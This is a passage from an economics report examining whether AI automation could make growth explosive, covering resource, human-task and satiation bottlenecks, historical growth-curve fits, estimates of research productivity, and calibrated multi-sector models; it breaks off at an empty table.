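This is why Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that disappointing research would prevent explosive growth. AI workers could still multiply. They admit that it may be harder for a growing number of AI workers to keep improving life for the same number of people than to supply a larger population with the same things. But many people are much poorer than the richest residents of their own countries. Raising everyone to that standard would increase output by orders of magnitude and need no new technology if resources were plentiful.

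A shortage of ideas is a serious threat to the welfare case if people still do most of the work. Nobody knows whether productivity can rise a hundredfold. If machines do nearly everything, the ideas we already have might be almost enough.

### Resources that machines cannot replace

Whether natural resources would stop the acceleration depends mainly on how well other inputs can substitute for them, which economists describe with a substitution parameter, $\rho$. At $\rho = 1$, two inputs are perfect substitutes. At $\rho = 0$, each keeps a constant share of income however scarce it becomes. When $\rho$ is below zero, they substitute poorly, and an input's share of income grows as it becomes scarcer.

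Natural resources now receive less than 5% of income. Trammell and Korinek first suppose that this share stays constant at 5% and that machines can do all the work. Capital then receives the other 95%. If productivity grows at a steady rate $g_A$, output grows at

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1 - 0.95} = 20\,g_A$$

Productivity growth of 1% a year would produce output growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is a third. Output would keep growing exponentially, without a ceiling, as long as productivity kept rising. If research also increases as the economy grows, growth can be hyperbolic. With $\beta = 3.1$, hyperbolic growth would require machines to do only about 16% of research tasks.

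A resource that substitutes poorly has a very different effect. Set today's output, and the quantities of the resource and of everything else, to 1. If the resource starts with a share $s$ of income and everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise only to

$$s^{1/\rho}$$

With $s = 0.05$, this is 400 times today's output at $\rho = -0.5$ and 20 times at $\rho = -1$. Growth stops accelerating well before that. If machines do all research and production, acceleration ends once the resource's share reaches 32%, because capital's share has then fallen to the threshold of 0.68. At $\rho = -1$, this happens when output is 6.4 times today's.

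A small income share today therefore does not guarantee a high ceiling. But these figures are for a fixed supply of the resource and no improvement in how well people use it. If the energy supply grew 80-fold, the ceiling at $\rho = -1$ would rise from 20 to 1,600. Better resource-saving technology would raise it in the same way, though Trammell and Korinek point out that growth would then depend on how quickly that technology improved.

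They also cite evidence that energy is hard to replace in the short run but much easier to replace over longer periods, as firms change their equipment and methods. Rare-earth metals are present in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can extract more. They therefore expect no hard resource constraint in the foreseeable future. Growth can continue far enough to support the welfare case if substitution improves with time or supplies can grow, but not if both assumptions fail.

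### Tasks that only people can do

People may keep doing some tasks however capable machines become. Trammell and Korinek mention sport, the arts, religious services, the oversight of AI systems, and childcare and other services in which customers value human contact. Jones notes that in research, computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

To see what ceiling such tasks would impose, suppose that production requires many equally important tasks and that machines can do a share $b$ of them. Spread the stock of machines $K$ evenly over those tasks and the workers $L$ evenly over the rest. Output is

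$$Y = \left[\,b\left(\frac{K}{b}\right)^{\rho} + (1-b)\left(\frac{L}{1-b}\right)^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is below zero, the first term vanishes as $K$ becomes very large. This leaves

$$Y \to (1-b)^{(1-\rho)/\rho}\,L$$

The table gives this limit as a multiple of what the workers would produce if they had to do every task themselves.

| Share of tasks that machines do ($b$) | $\rho = -0.5$ | $\rho = -1$ | $\rho = -2$ |
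|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

When $b = 0.9$ and $\rho = -1$, unlimited machines would raise output tenfold if the share of workers on the human tasks stayed the same. But automation also frees nine tenths of the workers, and moving them to the remaining tasks would raise output another tenfold.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links. Like Aghion and colleagues, they find that income explodes only when machines take over all of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if machines did 99% of the work, human oversight, the remaining 1%, would prevent a singularity.

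The tasks left to people would keep income from becoming infinite, but the ceiling could still be very high. With 1% of tasks left to people, it is 10,000 at $\rho = -1$. Even if tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, it would be 100.

The formula overstates future gains in two ways. Machines already do many tasks, so part of the gain has already happened. If machines already did half of all tasks and were plentiful, output at $\rho = -1$ would now be four times the all-human level, and automating 99% of tasks would multiply today's output by 2,500 rather than 10,000. The formula also assumes unlimited machines. At $b = 0.99$ and $\rho = -1$, output reaches half its limit only when machines do about 9,800 times as much work as people.

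But the ceiling rises as machines learn more tasks. If they took over 5% of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling at $\rho = -1$ would rise by about 11% a year. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new kinds of work would hold this process back forever, because people have a finite set of abilities and a machine that matched them all could do new jobs too. The speed of automation also matters within research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that if the share of research tasks that need people shrinks too slowly, those tasks come to determine the pace of progress and growth slows.

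Erdil and Besiroglu think people might insist on human providers for 5% to 10% of current tasks, much as chess fans still pay to watch human players who would lose to a computer. With $\rho$ at about $-0.4$, their formula gives a ceiling of 3,200 to 36,000 times today's output. With 25% of tasks and $\rho = -2$, the ceiling is only eight times today's output. This is the most uncertain of the ceilings because estimates of $\rho$ vary so much. The example's thousandfold rise is possible only if people are essential for no more than about 10% of tasks at $\rho = -0.5$, 3% at $\rho = -1$ and 1% at $\rho = -2$.

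### When people have enough

Growth could also stop because people no longer want more. *Comments from reviewer* estimates the income at which that might happen from Bill Gates's wealth, which rose by about $4 billion between 2017 and 2018. It takes that increase as a rough upper limit on what one person could consume in a year. Starting from world output of about $23,000 per person, everybody would reach that level in about 46 years if growth were 30% a year, or in around 600 years if it were 2%. *Comments from reviewer* asks what the point of further research would be after that.

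This limit is about 174,000 times today's average income. The example's ceiling of 1,000 times would be about $23 million a year per person, so on the reviewer's figures people would still want more at that income. Satiation might come much sooner, though. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the talk-show host Jay Leno owns more cars than anyone could drive regularly, and that even the rich have only 24 hours in a day. It argues that people's senses can take in only so much, which would limit the quality of life.

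Research could continue even if consumption stopped rising. The report's author replied to the reviewer that better technology could still improve people's lives without using more resources. The reviewer agreed and suggested that people might start to want more variety instead, in which case measured output could stagnate while innovation and happiness kept growing. The Foundation for American Innovation imagines virtual worlds in which anybody could own a thousand cars for the price of the electricity. Measured output might then fall as people became better off.

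People who value extra income less might save less, which would leave less money for machines and research. Trammell and Korinek show that, in the double-exponential economy described earlier, this would not stop the acceleration for any constant gamma, because the return on saving would rise fast enough to keep growth super-exponential. Lower saving would stop the acceleration only if gamma increased without limit, and quickly enough, as people got richer.

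Even a gamma of 2, which puts an upper bound on the utility of income, would therefore not stop growth in this model. Rivalry between states could also keep growth going. Forethought reports Binder's view that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back, partly because physical output is a source of military power. The greater danger for the welfare case may be that growth continues long after it stops benefiting people much.

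### How fast and how high

Erdil and Besiroglu assess whether each of these obstacles would prevent growth of 30% a year, assuming that AI can do most human work. They think scarce resources are unlikely to prevent it, and that physical limits and a preference for services provided by humans are very unlikely to. They are less confident in ruling out the obstacles as a group, and in models applied so far outside past experience. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives.

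They also try to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the beginning of farming, and one major new bottleneck appeared along the way, when population stopped growing in step with output. Treating this as a rate of one bottleneck per thirtyfold acceleration gives a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold. A single past event is very weak evidence, and after looking at particular resources they estimate a much lower probability.

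Sceptics put more weight on delays. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) argues that explosive growth would require businesses and consumers to adopt AI without friction. Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power, and automatic equipment took almost a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. Rinehart also quotes the economist Matt Clancy's warning that simplifications that are harmless in ordinary times may not be harmless when economists model a completely different economy.

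These arguments are mostly about how fast output grows, but the welfare case also depends on how high income gets. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a case in which output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years. That is growth of about 12% a year, so it fails their test for explosive growth, but it would take the economy far past the earlier example's ceiling. Output that rose tenfold in eight years and then stopped growing would pass the test but give the welfare case very little support.

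Some sceptics expect a high ceiling on living standards. The Foundation for American Innovation finds it hard to imagine growth ever staying at 30% a year, and thinks a faster acceleration would end sooner. But it expects people eventually to settle at an "absurdly high, but asymptotic" standard of living.

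## What historical data show about acceleration and the yield of research

The growth of world output has accelerated over the long run. According to Davidson's 2021 report, the growth rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years, and the second took about 500. A third would bring growth to 30% a year.

This record is the main empirical reason to take hyperbolic growth seriously. Modern data on research are less encouraging, because the United States has greatly increased its research effort without any lasting rise in productivity growth. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because for most of history higher output led to more people and so to more ideas, which no longer happens in rich countries.

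### Hyperbolas fitted to population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous 2,000 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes their equation as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

where $y$ is population and $s$ is a constant. This is the growth equation from the start of the report, with $p = 1 + B$. If $B$ is above zero, population becomes infinite at a finite date, which von Foerster's group put at Friday 13 November 2026. As Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

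The reasoning behind the equation was better than the forecast. If two groups of people each grow by 1% a year, so does their total, even if they never meet. The growth rate can depend on the total only if people affect one another. They may compete for land, which slows growth, or copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of the loop from ideas to food to people and back to ideas. In a simple version, the amount of land is fixed and food output is $A P^{a}$, where $P$ is the number of people and $a$ is below 1. Population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, so $P$ rises in proportion to $A^{1/(1-a)}$. Putting this into the research equation, with people as the research effort, gives

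$$g_P \propto P^{\,\lambda - \beta(1-a)}$$

where $g_P$ is the growth rate of population. Growth is hyperbolic if $\lambda/(1-a)$ exceeds $\beta$, which is the earlier one-sector condition with people in place of machines. If ideas don't get harder to find and $\lambda = 1$, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. One version of the test gave $B = 1.22$ with a standard error of 0.11, which is strong statistical evidence of acceleration. But the data for that estimate ended in 1960, just before birth rates fell across the world.

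A good fit doesn't prove that growth follows an equation with a singularity. In 1988, Ronald Lee modelled much the same feedback loop with a different equation that gives double-exponential growth, which has no singularity.

### A model that allows for accidents of history

Roodman studied gross world product rather than population because output seemed a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. The main series begins in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), a total of $1.6 billion. It ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

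Earlier researchers had mostly fitted smooth curves. Roodman added random shocks, so that the growth rate at each moment is roughly

$$s\,Y^{B} + \delta + \text{shock}$$

where $Y$ is output and $\delta$ allows for gradual decay. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years also delays everything that depends on the wheel. Roodman estimated the equation from the change between each observation and the next, then simulated thousands of alternative histories.

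The preferred estimate is $B = 0.55$, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the real observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The median simulation starting from 2019 reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

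That tiny probability assumes the equation is right. A rough check is to compare the growth rates it implies with the real ones. On a smooth hyperbola, the growth rate is $1/(Bn)$, where $n$ is the number of years left before the singularity.

| Date | Growth implied by $B = 0.55$ and a singularity in 2047 | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1400 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Shortly after 1900 | 1.3% | 3% |
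| 2019 | 6.5% | 3.7% (average since 2000) |

The curve fits the 6,400 years of data remarkably well overall, but it fits the last century or so badly. Roodman found the same problem by fitting the model only to the data before each observation and then using it to predict that observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The observations since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered through history instead of coming in runs.

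The projected date has also moved later. Roodman's median date for the explosion was 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. The date moved by 16 years while 19 years passed, so the projected explosion was only three years closer.

Roodman treats the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and does not expect infinite output. Growth could speed up again, most plausibly through AI, but output could also shrink. In one simulation, economic activity uses up natural resources faster than they recover. Output accelerates much as it did in the past before falling to almost nothing.

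### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman used population figures from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Different authors' population figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they often copied or adjusted one another's numbers. Roodman weighted the observations using a database that lists the uncertainty as 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700.

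The income figures are even less reliable. The $400 for 10,000 BCE is an assumed subsistence level. For most dates before 1500, Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person falls slightly in his data, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

Errors of this size don't remove the acceleration. When Roodman lowered the older figures by their full margin of error, $B$ fell to 0.49 and the median explosion date moved to 2050. When he raised them, $B$ was 0.62 and the median date was 2043. Output rose about 46,000-fold after 10,000 BCE, far more than any plausible error, so doubling or halving the starting figure makes little difference.

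The estimates are more sensitive to the choice of observations. Using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 lowers $B$ from 0.55 to 0.43. If the data start a million years ago and include the annual figures, the model implies a 97.8% chance that humanity never takes off. If they start in 10,000 BCE and use the ten-yearly figures, it implies that take-off is almost certain.

Most of the acceleration before the industrial era was in population, which is a more serious limitation for the welfare case. In the figures that Roodman takes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, average world income was $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. The model fits income per person much less well than total output. When Roodman fitted it to income per person, the median simulation exploded before 6600 BCE. So the long record is much better evidence that a growing economy can support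 an ever larger population than that it makes each person richer.

### One curve or several eras?

The same data could also come from a few separate periods of steady growth. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, each with its own growth rate. The fastest component starts out too small to notice and eventually dominates.

An invented example shows how this can look like a hyperbola. Suppose a traditional economy grows by 0.1% a year, and a modern sector that starts at one thousandth of its size grows by 3%. Total growth begins at about 0.1%, reaches 1.55% after 238 years and then levels off just below 3%. Someone studying the first two centuries would see growth rising faster and faster and might forecast a singularity, even though each sector grows at a constant rate.

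If growth has followed a single hyperbola, its rate should keep rising as output rises. If history instead consists of separate eras, the rate stays roughly constant until another era begins, and the current rate can't be used to predict when that will happen. Hanson extrapolated from past eras and suggested that output might double in a matter of days in the next one. The separate-eras reading therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it rests on only two or three past transitions.

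The run of high values in the 19th century and low ones recently favours separate eras, or at least a break around the Industrial Revolution. But the single curve covers 12,000 years with very few parameters, and on Roodman's graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. The data can't show which description is right, and they are also consistent with hyperbolic growth that has stopped.

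### Steady growth and smaller families

The strongest historical evidence against continued acceleration is the record of the richest countries. Davidson reports that income per person there has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. In the United States, it has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, making people nearly 30 times richer. On the example path, a 30-fold rise in income would also make growth 30 times faster, but US growth barely changed.

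Trammell and Korinek call constant exponential growth a recent anomaly in the longer historical record. That is fair, but growth has been constant for the two centuries with the best data, and this is growth in living standards rather than total output. Davidson gives some weight to both the recent trend and the long-run one, relying more on the recent trend for the near future and more on the long-run trend for distant dates.

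The demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones, could explain why the acceleration stopped. It broke the loop described earlier in richer countries from about 1880. The rest of the world followed, and average births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made skills more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one.

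Once population stops responding to output, capital is the main input that still grows as output grows. Capital's share is now about a third, which is too low to meet the condition for hyperbolic growth described earlier.

The timing fits reasonably well. World output has grown more slowly than Roodman's model predicts since about 1960, and world population growth peaked in 1968. But this is a single event, and other things changed in the same period.

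Smaller families need not break the feedback loop if each child becomes a more productive researcher. In one of Roodman's simulations, better technology reduces investment in population but increases investment in education, and the economy still explodes. However, the simulation lets education grow without limit, while a person can spend only so many years in school.

Steady income growth is hard to explain by population growth alone. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but income growth didn't fall with it. The usual explanation is that research effort kept rising because a larger share of people became researchers. That share can't rise forever, so steady income growth may be temporary.

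### Measuring what research yields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth that research produces with the effort that goes into it. They made a rough estimate of the number of full-time researchers by dividing US spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of male graduates. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or by about 4% a year. Productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen, so each researcher now contributes far less to it.

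To turn this into an estimate, take the research equation and ask how the growth rate itself changes:

$$\frac{\dot g_A}{g_A} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

More research effort raises productivity growth, and harder ideas lower it. If productivity growth is steady, the two effects cancel and

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

For the US economy from 1930 to 2015, Bloom and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to 0.32 after allowing for the fall in productivity growth.

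Such data give only the ratio, so values of 0.1 and 0.31 fit this long-run trend as well as 1 and 3.1 do. Research can still be a good investment when the ratio is a third, because a small rise in productivity benefits the entire economy.

Bloom and colleagues found the same decline in particular industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

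Bloom and colleagues use constant percentage growth as their benchmark. This is the right measure for the question here, because people's incomes also grow in percentage terms and the condition for hyperbolic growth depends on percentages. *Should-Read*, a comment on the Equitable Growth site, questions this benchmark, and an absolute measure does give a different result. If chip density doubles every two years for 45 years, it rises about six-million-fold, and each researcher then adds over 300,000 times as much density a year as in the 1970s. By that measure, research productivity has risen.

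### Are researchers getting worse?

Part of the decline may have occurred because the research profession took in less able people as it grew. The correction for this mentioned earlier comes from *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024). The fall in average ability should stop once the share of people doing research stops rising, whereas beta describes a permanent problem.

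Ability is hard to observe, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of US workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and earnings among graduates became much more unequal. Ekerdt and Wu also tracked individuals over time and found that people who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than average. Using these facts in a model of career choice, they estimate that average research ability fell by 49%.

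Correcting for this raises the ratio of lambda to beta by a factor of 1.85. This brings Bloom and colleagues' figure to about 0.6, the ratio of 3/5 mentioned earlier. Ekerdt and Wu's own example gives a much higher ratio. In their example, the number of researchers has grown by 2.6% a year since 1960 and productivity by 1.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.58 before the correction and 1.08 after it.

The difference matters because a ratio above 1 removes the need to automate production as well. The higher figure depends on productivity growth of 1.5%. With 1% growth, the corrected ratio is only about 0.7.

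The size of the correction depends on the strong assumption that the whole increase in earnings inequality among graduates reflects a wider range of abilities. Other changes in the labour market could also have made pay more unequal, in which case ability has fallen by less than the model implies. Ekerdt and Wu defend the assumption by noting that their results imply about the same effect of college expansion on graduate pay as an earlier study by other economists.

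In the appendix to a newer version, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate the decline at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, which is nearly the same yearly rate, about 1.2%. They also add some evidence that doesn't depend on pay. Scientists and engineers in a younger generation scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in an older one, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 40% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustments for year, field and number of co-inventors.

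Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge another possible explanation for the patent evidence. If new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, their early work will be less influential even if they are just as able. That would be the burden of knowledge described earlier, which is part of beta.

### Chips, software and the rest of the economy

The ratio varies greatly with the technology and the data. The table's figures for rich countries and chips are rough calculations from growth rates, and the chip figure is based on the assumption that the 18-fold increase in researchers took 45 years.

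| Data | Yearly growth of research effort | Yearly growth of technology | $\lambda/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 (Bloom and colleagues) | about 4% | flat or falling | 0.3 |
| The same, corrected for ability | – | – | 0.6 |
| US economy since 1960 (Ekerdt and Wu's example) | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.6 |
| The same, corrected for ability | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| 18 rich countries, 1980–2010 | 2.3% | about 1% | 0.4 |
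| Chip density since the early 1970s | 6.4% | 35% | about 5 |

Although chip researchers have become far less productive by Bloom and colleagues' measure, their field still has a very high ratio of growth in chip density to growth in research effort, since density rose by a factor of millions with an 18-fold increase in effort.

Density is an engineering measure, and doubling it doesn't double what a computer is worth to its users. If computing power had to rise fourfold to double its economic value, a ratio of 5 measured in density would be 2.5 measured in value. These numbers therefore don't mean that research on chips is 15 times as good for the economy as research in general.

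Progress in other industries causes a second problem. Chipmakers rely on better lasters, materials and design software, which other people invented. If $g_S$ is the growth of this outside knowledge and $\sigma$ is its effect on chip research, steady progress requires

$$\beta g_A = \lambda g_R + \sigma g_S$$

The table divides chip progress by the growth in chip researchers, so its ratio includes progress that came from outside knowledge. If outside knowledge contributed as much as the growth in chip researchers did, the true ratio would be half as large. Automating chip research alone would speed up only the progress that comes from chip researchers, so the smaller ratio is the relevant one for estimating its effect.

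The earlier figure for software, a ratio above 1, similarly depends on how computing power is counted. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of programmers in a field grows by 20% a year, the computing power for their experiments by 60%, and the efficiency of their programs by 40%. Counting only programmers as research effort gives a ratio of 2. If programmers and computing power each count for half of research effort, effort grows by 40% and the ratio falls to 1. The same record can therefore put software well above the threshold or right on it.

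### Other reasons to doubt the ratio

Even for the whole economy, the ratio depends on how economists measure research. Official figures for research spending leave out much of what inventors, managers and workers do to improve production. If firms in the 1930s did a lot of research that nobody recorded, research effort has grown more slowly than it seems. Halving the estimated growth rate of effort would double the ratio.

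Official statistics may also miss some of the results, because new and better products are hard to measure. To allow for this, the economic historian Brad De Long added an extra fourfold rise in world output between 1800 and 2000, or about 0.7% a year. If productivity in the United States had grown that much faster than measured since 1930, the ratio would rise from about a third to about a half. Roodman left out this adjustment because products also improved before 1800, by an amount that nobody can measure.

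Dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of wages has the opposite effect. Bloom and colleagues divide by wages to estimate how many people the spending could employ, while Roodman divides by consumer prices because research in his model uses up ordinary output. Prices have risen more slowly than wages, so Roodman's method makes research effort appear to grow faster and raises beta from 3.1 to 4.0. His measure may be better for machine researchers, which a laboratory would buy instead of employ. With research fully automated, using it would raise the share of production that machines must do from 68% to 75%.

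Some defenders of fully endogenous growth accept the trend but explain it with values of lambda and beta close to zero, which would make the ratio uninformative.

In principle, the speed of adjustment could distinguish between the two explanations. When the growth rate of research effort changes, productivity growth moves towards its new level at a rate of roughly $\beta g_A$. With productivity growth of 1.25% a year, half of the adjustment takes about 18 years if $\beta = 3.1$ and about 180 years if $\beta = 0.31$. This difference is hard to test in practice because good data on research go back less than a century, and wars, depressions and policy changes also affected growth over that period.

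Doubling research effort would double the rate of progress if $\lambda = 1$ but raise it by only 7% if $\lambda = 0.1$.

### Why growth could accelerate while ideas got harder to find

Falling research productivity seems to contradict thousands of years of acceleration, but the two are compatible. Suppose that capital, population and education all grow out of past output, and that society spends a constant share of output on research. With $\lambda = 1$ and constant returns to the other inputs, the acceleration in Roodman's equation is

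$$B = \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

This is above zero for any positive beta. Growth accelerates more slowly when ideas get harder to find, but it still accelerates. If fixed natural resources account for a tenth of production, growth is still hyperbolic as long as beta is below 10.

The historical value $B = 0.55$ corresponds to a beta of about 0.8. Roodman's modern estimate of beta, 4.0, would give $B = 0.2$. Taken literally, these figures mean that the difficulty of finding ideas has grown much faster in the United States since 1930 than in the world since the beginning of farming. Beta may have risen as technology advanced, which would make a future acceleration less likely. But the historical figure is inferred indirectly from very rough data, and it assumes that all inputs responded to output in the same way throughout history.

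The value of $B$ greatly affects when the singularity would occur. If all inputs began growing with output again, and world growth started at its recent rate of 3.7%, the singularity would be about 50 years away at $B = 0.55$ and 135 years away at $B = 0.2$.

The historical evidence therefore supports the general mechanism better than any particular forecast. Growth could speed up again, even though new ideas are now harder to find, if machines expanded research effort as growing populations once did.

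### From human researchers to machines

None of these data come from an economy in which machines do the research. A human researcher takes more than 20 years to raise and educate, while a laboratory can copy an AI system as soon as it has the hardware. This shorter delay would speed up the loop. But copies of one system might share the same blind spots, so a million of them might make fewer different discoveries than a million people.

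Historical changes in research effort were also very gradual. US effort took about 80 years to rise 23-fold, which left time to build laboratories and finish long experiments. If the same increase happened in three years, many researchers might be waiting for the same equipment or experiment. Lambda could then be much lower than the historical record suggests, at least at first.

The aggregate data also cannot separate weaker recruits, the burden of knowledge and a shortage of easy discoveries, which would affect machines differently, as explained earlier. To tell these causes apart, economists would need to see what happens when the number of machine researchers changes while their ability, their equipment and the problems they work on stay the same.

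## What calibrated models say about the automation needed

Economists cannot yet observe an economy in which machines do the research, so they put the ratios measured for human researchers into models and calculate how much automation would make growth hyperbolic. In one model, AI needs to take over only 13% of the tasks that people do now, while in another, growth becomes hyperbolic only once machines have taken over practically all of them.

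### Research sectors that help one another

The one-sector condition treats technology as a single quantity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues split technology into AI software, computing hardware and general research, which covers everything else. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the model in plain terms.

Two feedback loops connect these sectors. In the technological loop, better software and chips allow more and better AI researchers, which improve software and chips further. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of that output buys more chips to run more AI.

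A simplified version of the model shows how the loops add up. Let $C$ be the effective AI workforce, which grows with the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software. Let $f_Y$, $f_S$, $f_H$ and $f_G$ be the shares of today's human tasks that AI takes over in production, software research, hardware research and general research. The number of people stays constant.

In the long run, each technology grows at its ratio of lambda to beta, times the automated share of its research, times the growth rate of $C$. The ratios, which come from the historical data described earlier, are about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. Capital deepening multiplies the effect of general research by 1.5, which gives 0.48. Output, and with it the number of chips, therefore grows at $(f_Y + 0.48f_G)$ times the growth rate of $C$. Adding the improvements in software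 and hardware gives

$$g_C = (f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.48f_G)\,g_C$$

If the sum in brackets is below 1, a 1% larger AI workforce leads to less than 1% of further growth, and the process fades. Growth is hyperbolic if

$$f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.48f_G > 1$$

| Where AI takes over tasks | Calculation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 1 / 7.48 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 / 6 | 17% |
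| Hardware research only | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 / 1 | 100% |

These thresholds are much lower than the one-sector model's because chips and software keep improving. Without those improvements, and with general research fully automated, AI would have to take over 52% of people's production tasks. Capital already accounts for a third of production, so this would raise the machines' share to 0.68, the same threshold as in the one-sector model.

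Most of the difference comes from hardware. With these weights, automating a task in hardware research counts five times as much as automating one in production, and about ten times as much as automating one in general research. (Davidson and colleagues say it counts ten times as much as in production, which doesn't match these weights.) But the hardware ratio of 5 may be too high, for the reasons given earlier. Halving it would raise the threshold for all sectors from 13% to 20%, and the threshold for hardware alone from 20% to 40%.

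If the population is growing, automation speeds up growth even before it reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The simplified equations give a similar result: growth is 1.5 times its original rate with 5% of tasks automated, 3.6 times with 10% and 8.6 times with 12%. An economy slightly below the threshold could therefore grow very fast in the long run.

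### A singularity within six years

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

Under this condition, the extra 5% matters because fully automated software research contributes exactly 1, which is only enough for steady exponential growth. Among the other sectors, production adds 0.05, hardware 0.25 and general research 0.024, which brings the total to 1.32.

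The singularity comes so soon because AI is already improving quickly. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Together, these trends amount to roughly a tenfold improvement each year. By comparison, income in the example path starts out growing by 1% a year.

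People may not become very rich even if the equations have a singularity. In the simplified model with 5% of tasks automated, a 1% larger AI workforce raises output by only about 0.07%. Doubling output would take about 12,000 times as much AI work. Raising it a thousandfold would take about $10^{40}$ times as much, far more than the physical limit of about $10^{17}$ virtual workers given earlier would allow.

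A real economy would therefore probably hit some limit at an income far below the example's ceiling, so the welfare case depends on automation continuing to spread through the rest of the economy after the acceleration begins.

### Counting tasks can mislead

The 13% figure also depends on a strong assumption about substitution. In Davidson and colleagues' main model, every task keeps a constant share of spending, however cheap it becomes. If AI takes over tasks that account for 13% of spending, those tasks still account for 13% after AI has become a million times cheaper. A given percentage increase in AI work therefore has the same percentage effect on output, however much work AI already does.

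As machines took over more tasks in the past, those tasks became cheaper and took up a smaller share of spending. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If every task had kept an equal and constant share of spending, capital's share would have risen from about a third to about four fifths.

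Computers show the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3%.

So AI could take over far more than 13% of tasks without growth becoming hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth depends on how large a share of spending goes to the automated tasks and whether that share lasts.

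Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. They use the term "endogenous dampening" for the way AI work has less and less effect on output as it becomes abundant. But they also show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

The bottleneck formula used earlier gives a sense of how fast that is. Economists often measure substitution by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. It equals 1 when spending shares are constant and is lower when tasks substitute poorly. If $b$ is the share of tasks that machines do and $g$ is the growth rate of machine work per person, machines keep a constant share of spending if

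$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{b}{1-b} = (1-\sigma)\,g$$

Suppose that machine work doubles every year and that AI has just reached the 13% threshold. The table shows how much of today's human work AI would have to do later to keep its share of spending at 13%.

| Years later | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
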